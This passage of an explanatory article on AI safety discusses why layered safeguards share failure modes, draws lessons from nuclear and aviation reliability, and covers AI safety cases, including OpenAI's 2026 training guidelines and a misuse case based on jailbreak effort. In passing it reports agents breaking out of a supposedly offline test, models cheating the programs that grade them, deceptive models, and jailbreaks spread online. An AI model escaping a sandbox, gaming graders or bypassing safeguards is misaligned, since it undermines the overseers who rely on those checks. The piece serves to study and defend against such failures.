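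Dung and Mai think combining two other techniques is more promising. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breakers, changes a model's internal states and doesn't depend on anyone judging its answers. The two techniques have mostly different weaknesses, but according to the study's table, dangerous generalisation threatens both, as it does every technique except Scientist AI. It could therefore defeat several combined alignment techniques at once, just as stealing a copy of a model lets an attacker avoid all of its filters.

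The study consists of reasoned judgements and involved no experiments. Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory, and it is sometimes inconsistent. Their table, for instance, marks amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A mark in the table means only that a condition creates some real chance of failure, so nobody can calculate a β from it. None of the seven conditions is an attack on the model. Since most of the techniques rely on neural networks that attackers can fool, an eighth column for adversarial examples would probably have made the overlap look worse.

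Still, Yang's measurements fit well with Dung and Mai's argument that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as other techniques.

### How other industries certify rare failures

Nuclear power stations also rely on layers. Dung and Mai note that they need dependable normal operation, as well as monitoring and emergency plans in case it fails. Regulators accept claims that failures in nuclear power and aviation will be very rare partly because engineers know a lot about the parts. A manufacturer may have records of thousands of similar pumps that have done the same job for decades, and the pumps change little from year to year.

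Engineers in these industries also look for shared causes of failure. They run cables along different routes, put generators in separate rooms and buy backup instruments from different makers. These measures give them a physical reason to expect failures to be independent. Without such a reason, it would take the three million test requests to establish independence.

Engineers still sometimes fail to make backups independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. More than a hundred people died. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In both cases the backups were sound, but a single event could disable nearly all of them.

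Software is closer to AI, because every copy contains the same mistakes. Aviation regulators generally ask developers to trace each part of a flight-control program to a written requirement and to review and test it carefully, rather than to prove by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody can trace a neural network this way, because its weights don't correspond to requirements that a person wrote.

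AI developers also lack stable parts. They replace their models every few months, and a safeguard's record in one setting may not predict how well it works in another. Yang's rule list missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set drawn from subjects the rules weren't written for. During Yang's tests, the supplier of one AI judge ran a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, the kind of unannounced swap that would alarm an aircraft maker.

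The biggest difference is that somebody who wants to misuse a model will look for whatever its filters have in common, while engine debris doesn't search for the place where the hydraulic lines run close together. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier reliability research arguing that the reliability of a redundant system is determined by failures that happen together, and that in security the attacker is their common cause.

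AI developers have a large advantage over older industries because they can run a model through a million simulated emergencies overnight. Aircraft makers can't crash airliners on that scale to test them. If the simulations are realistic enough, AI developers should be able to find many shared weaknesses much faster.

### Safety cases

In some of these industries, a developer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which requires the argument to cover "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model used as a chatbot therefore wouldn't cover the same model when it controls a laboratory.

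The argument starts from one main claim, such as "this model will not help an amateur make a nerve agent", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In one version, called an inability case, developers argue that the model doesn't know enough to help. This doesn't require adversarial robustness, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. As models improve, developers can no longer make this argument and have to rely on their safeguards.

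*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for AI nascent. OpenAI took up the idea after break-ins by AI agents that summer. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

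*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes proposed rules that require someone outside the group that wrote the case to write a dissent, which must look for flaws in the case and estimate the risk separately. Under these rules, the head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader can each veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new flaw might undermine it. A good dissent could challenge the assumption that the safeguards are independent of one another.

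The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By November, though, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to public release and four layers of protection intended to back one another up.

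In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the September guidelines a good aspirational list and thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he didn't think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about how much they relied on listing risks one by one. The people who decide whether a case is good enough also work for the company that wants to continue the run. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed in December that every company should have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass set levels of ability, but they left open who would enforce this.

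### What a case would have to say about robustness

No developer could honestly claim in a safety case that a model has no jailbreaks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead base the argument on how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. A hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards and estimates the effort required. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter, and keeps updating the result while the system is in use.

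For example, suppose a thousand people a year would try to misuse a model if it were easy, and only one in a hundred has the skill and patience to find a jailbreak. The safeguards reduce the number who succeed from a thousand to ten. If one of the ten posts the jailbreak online, the rest no longer need any skill. About three of them will try it each day, so a company that blocks it within a day lets through about three, and one that takes a month lets through more than eighty. The case for relying on imperfect safeguards therefore has to cover both how hard jailbreaks are to find and how fast the company notices and fixes them.

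If a single successful attack could kill a great many people, the developer would have to show that users who find a jailbreak would still fail for some other reason, such as a laboratory supplier refusing their orders. A prompt that gets past the model's filters won't get past the supplier, so the supplier's screening may be a more independent safeguard than another AI filter. But a capable model might help its user write a convincing order.

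The developer would also have to show that its testers were as good as the attackers it expects, and that they attacked all the safeguards working together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist of "defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail. The checklist covers whether developers have allowed for attackers who improve, whether they have looked for evidence against their own claims, and whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. For example, two products might each pass alone, but an attacker could use one to get past the other's safeguards.

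A safety case for a training run has to address how training searches for weaknesses in the programs that grade the model's work. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to repair faulty tasks, penalise attempts to cheat and track whether models recognise tests. A safety case needs the stronger claim that training won't find a dangerous way to score well. Developers have no measure equivalent to expert hours for how close a training run is to finding one. They can count how often agents cheat on tasks they have checked, but in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that was supposed to be offline.
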